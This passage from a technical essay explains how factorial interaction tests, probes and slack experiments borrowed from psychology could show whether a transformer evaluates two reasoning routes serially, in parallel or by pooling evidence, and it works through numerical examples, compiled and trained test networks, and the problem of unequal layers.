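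Researchers can remove this link by reusing the scaling factors from the intact run. Fixing all of B's activations at their values from that run would also remove it, but would hide serial processing. If the network starts on B only after finishing A, weakening A should delay the changes in B's activations, and fixing those activations would prevent the delay.

### Checking with two probes

A researcher can train one probe to detect whether route A leads out and another to detect whether route B does, using prompts in which the two outcomes vary independently. The training set should include both weakened and intact routes. Otherwise, a probe may detect the outcome of a weakened route late only because it wasn't trained on any.

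The researcher can use the probes to check selective influence on each prompt. In an ordinary parallel network, weakening A should not change the layer at which B's outcome becomes readable.

A serial network would fail this check even if selective influence holds. In the example, a serial network that starts with A finishes B at layer 20 when A is intact and at layer 26 when A is weakened. Following B still takes six layers, but it starts six layers later. So a shift in B's finishing layer can mean either that processing is serial or that selective influence has failed. If B has only been delayed, all of its processing should shift by as many layers as A's finish did, and weakening B should not affect A.

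The probes can also reveal a network that follows only the easier route. Suppose it takes a weakened route only when both are weakened. The probability that its answer is unresolved is 0.80 with both routes weakened and 0.50 otherwise, which gives an SIC of +0.30. The curve is positive, as in a race, but the probes can never read the outcome of the unused route. A race with these probabilities would also give a smaller SIC, +0.09.

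### Networks with a known answer

Before trusting the test on a language model, researchers should try it on networks whose architecture they chose. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a human-written program into the weights of a transformer. The compiler orders dependent steps correctly and tries to combine independent steps in the same layer, so a program that follows two routes separately would tend to become a parallel network. To make a serial network, the programmer could make route A's result an input to the first step of route B, even if B doesn't need it. In a pooled version, the program would add up the evidence from both routes without storing a result for either.

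Compiled networks are unrealistically tidy, though, because each variable has its own part of the residual stream and there is no normalisation step. Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested 129 compiled networks, and in 99 of them they found practically no interaction between a component and the rest of the network. A compiled step also always takes the same number of layers, so weakening its input would probably cause errors instead of delays.

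Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, offer a more realistic alternative by training transformers to follow a prescribed program. They replace one of the program's variables with its value from another input, replace the activations of the matching part of the network in the same way, and train the network until the two outputs agree. They also swap activations in parts that have no role in the program and penalise any change in the output, so that the network can't carry out the program's computation there. Most of their 86 networks took one to eight hours to train on a single graphics processor.

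A factorial test would require the prescribed program's evaluations to vary in length. The program could gather evidence about a route layer by layer until it has enough, with less evidence per layer for a weakened route. Researchers could train serial, parallel and pooled versions on the same prompts and measure how often the test labels each one correctly.

The set should include networks that are likely to fool the test, such as one with self-repair, one that follows a single random route, and a parallel one that divides a fixed total rate between the routes. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) does something similar with an artificial system of 64 components. One planted effect in that system appears only when two components change together, and another pair imitates self-repair.

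*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) warns against relying only on systems with known answers. Researchers who know the answer may steer the analysis towards it, and simple test cases favour methods that find simple mechanisms. One precaution is to have one team build the networks and another diagnose them without being told which is which. Lindsay's own suggestion is to apply a method to ordinary trained networks and test its conclusions with further experiments.

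### Layers of unequal size

Layers are not equal units of work. One layer may do most of the work of following a route, while the next contributes almost nothing. Let t be the amount of processing done so far and g(t) the layer by which the network has done it. As long as g always increases, an answer that needs more than t units of processing is exactly one that settles after layer g(t). The survivor function is therefore the same at layer g(t) as it was at t, in all four conditions, and so:

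SIC at layer g(t) = SIC(t)

As with any measure that stretches some parts of the time scale, the curve keeps its pattern of signs, but the area under it changes. This area is the mean interaction contrast (MIC):

MIC in layers = ∫ SIC(t) · g′(t) dt

The factor g′(t) is the number of layers the network needs per unit of processing at that point. If the curve is entirely positive or entirely negative, the MIC has the same sign. But if a serial network follows both routes, the curve is negative at first and positive later, and the two parts cancel in the MIC only if g′ is about the same for both.

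In the single-prompt example, the serial network's contrast was −1 for six layers and then +1 for six layers. Suppose that layers from 26 upwards do only half as much work as the earlier ones. With both routes weakened, the answer then settles at layer 38 instead of 32. The positive stretch lasts twelve layers and the MIC is +6, so the serial network looks like a pooled one. If those layers did twice as much work as the earlier ones, the answer would settle at layer 29 and the MIC would be −3. Without an independent measure of how much work each layer does, the factorial test can't reliably separate serial exhaustive processing from pooling.

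Another difficulty is that the researcher can measure the curve only at the end of each layer. In the example, the pooled network's dip lasted two layers. If the network gathered evidence four times as fast, the dip would last half a layer and could be missed, leaving a curve like that of a race.

The rescaling may also differ from prompt to prompt. This doesn't harm a curve that is entirely positive or entirely negative, but it can blur a curve that has both signs, because one prompt's negative stretch may overlap with another's positive one. A looped model has an advantage here because it runs the same layers each time, though later loops may still do less than earlier ones.

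### Pooling as the default

Coactive processing is a rather special case in psychology, but in a transformer it is the first explanation to rule out. Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so the components' direct contributions to a word's score also add together, to a good approximation, as Rushing and Nanda point out. If some heads respond to signs that route A works and others to signs that route B works, the score for "yes" will combine their contributions without any part of the network having evaluated either route.

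The output score would not reveal this kind of pooling, because the interaction is zero when effects on the output add, as Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove. But in the pooled example, where the evidence adds exactly, the layers at which the answer settles do show an interaction, with an MIC of 22 − 18 − 18 + 16 = +2. A positive MIC in layers is therefore not enough to show a race between separate evaluations.

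Comparing versions of the same prompt can help distinguish a race from pooling. In a race, weakening the slower route changes nothing if the faster one has already settled the answer. In the example race, A finishes first, so the answer settles at layer 14 whether or not B is weakened. The pooled network combines evidence from both routes, so weakening B delays the answer from layer 16 to layer 18. If weakening the slower route makes no difference on most prompts, pooling is unlikely, unless the delays are too short to detect when counting in whole layers.

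### Does slowing A delay the start of B?

With access to the activations, researchers can also slow the evaluation of one route and see how this affects the other. Psychologists have long run similar experiments in which people do two quick tasks in close succession. The second response is usually delayed, an effect called the psychological refractory period. According to *Delays without Mistakes*, the most convincing evidence for a serial bottleneck comes from "slack" experiments, in which researchers change how long particular stages take.

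Suppose the second task has to wait for the first at some stage. If the experimenter lengthens an earlier stage of the second task, for example by making a symbol fainter and slower to read, the response may not come any later, because the person would have been waiting anyway.

Brain scans show a similar delay. In *Ultrafast fMRI reveals serial queuing of information processing during multitasking*, researchers decoded information about each task from brain regions involved in many kinds of demanding work. When the tasks came close together, information about the second task peaked about 697 milliseconds later than when people did one task alone, while the timing of the first was unchanged. With a longer gap, neither was delayed. Psychologists still disagree about how strict the bottleneck is, and *Efficient multitasking* cites experiments in which central work on the second task overlapped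 with the first.

In a network, the researcher can do two things. One is to weaken route A and see whether B's outcome becomes readable later. The other is to hold B back by blocking all processing of its description until layer 14. If the network wouldn't have started on B before then, this costs nothing. With the same processing times as before, the outcomes of the two routes would become readable at these layers:

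| System | No intervention | A weakened | B held back until layer 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial, A first | A 14, B 20 | A 20, B 26 | A 14, B 20 |
| Parallel, independent | A 14, B 16 | A 20, B 16 | A 14, B 20 |
| Parallel, fixed total rate | A 18, B 20 | A 26, B 22 | A 14, B 20 |

The network with a fixed total rate works on both routes at half speed until one is done. Its answer settles at the same layer as the serial network's in each column, but the probes can distinguish the two networks. Holding B back lets this network finish A four layers earlier, because A then gets the full rate. It doesn't change when the serial network finishes A, because A already had full capacity there.

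These comparisons depend more on the order of events than on the exact number of layers, so they can also help separate serial processing from pooling when layers are unequal. The researcher has to repeat them with the roles reversed, because a serial network may start with B. The order may also differ between prompts, so each prompt needs its own analysis.

Holding B back works less well in an ordinary transformer, because its layers are not interchangeable. If only layers 10 to 15 have learned to follow a route, blocking B until layer 14 prevents most of its evaluation instead of postponing it. Similarly, a model can fail a two-step question, such as the earlier one about Obama's wife, when it finishes the first step too late for the second. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) traces the first step to early layers and the second to later ones. It reports that back-patching, which copies activations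 from a later layer into an earlier one, can correct the answer.

A looped network is a better starting point for a serial control than two-step questions, because the layers that follow a route run again on every loop, so B can begin a few loops later. Slowing the first step of a two-step question should delay the second if the model works through the steps layer by layer, but *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) disputes that models do this. It also suggests that back-patching helps because it makes the second fact easier to recall.
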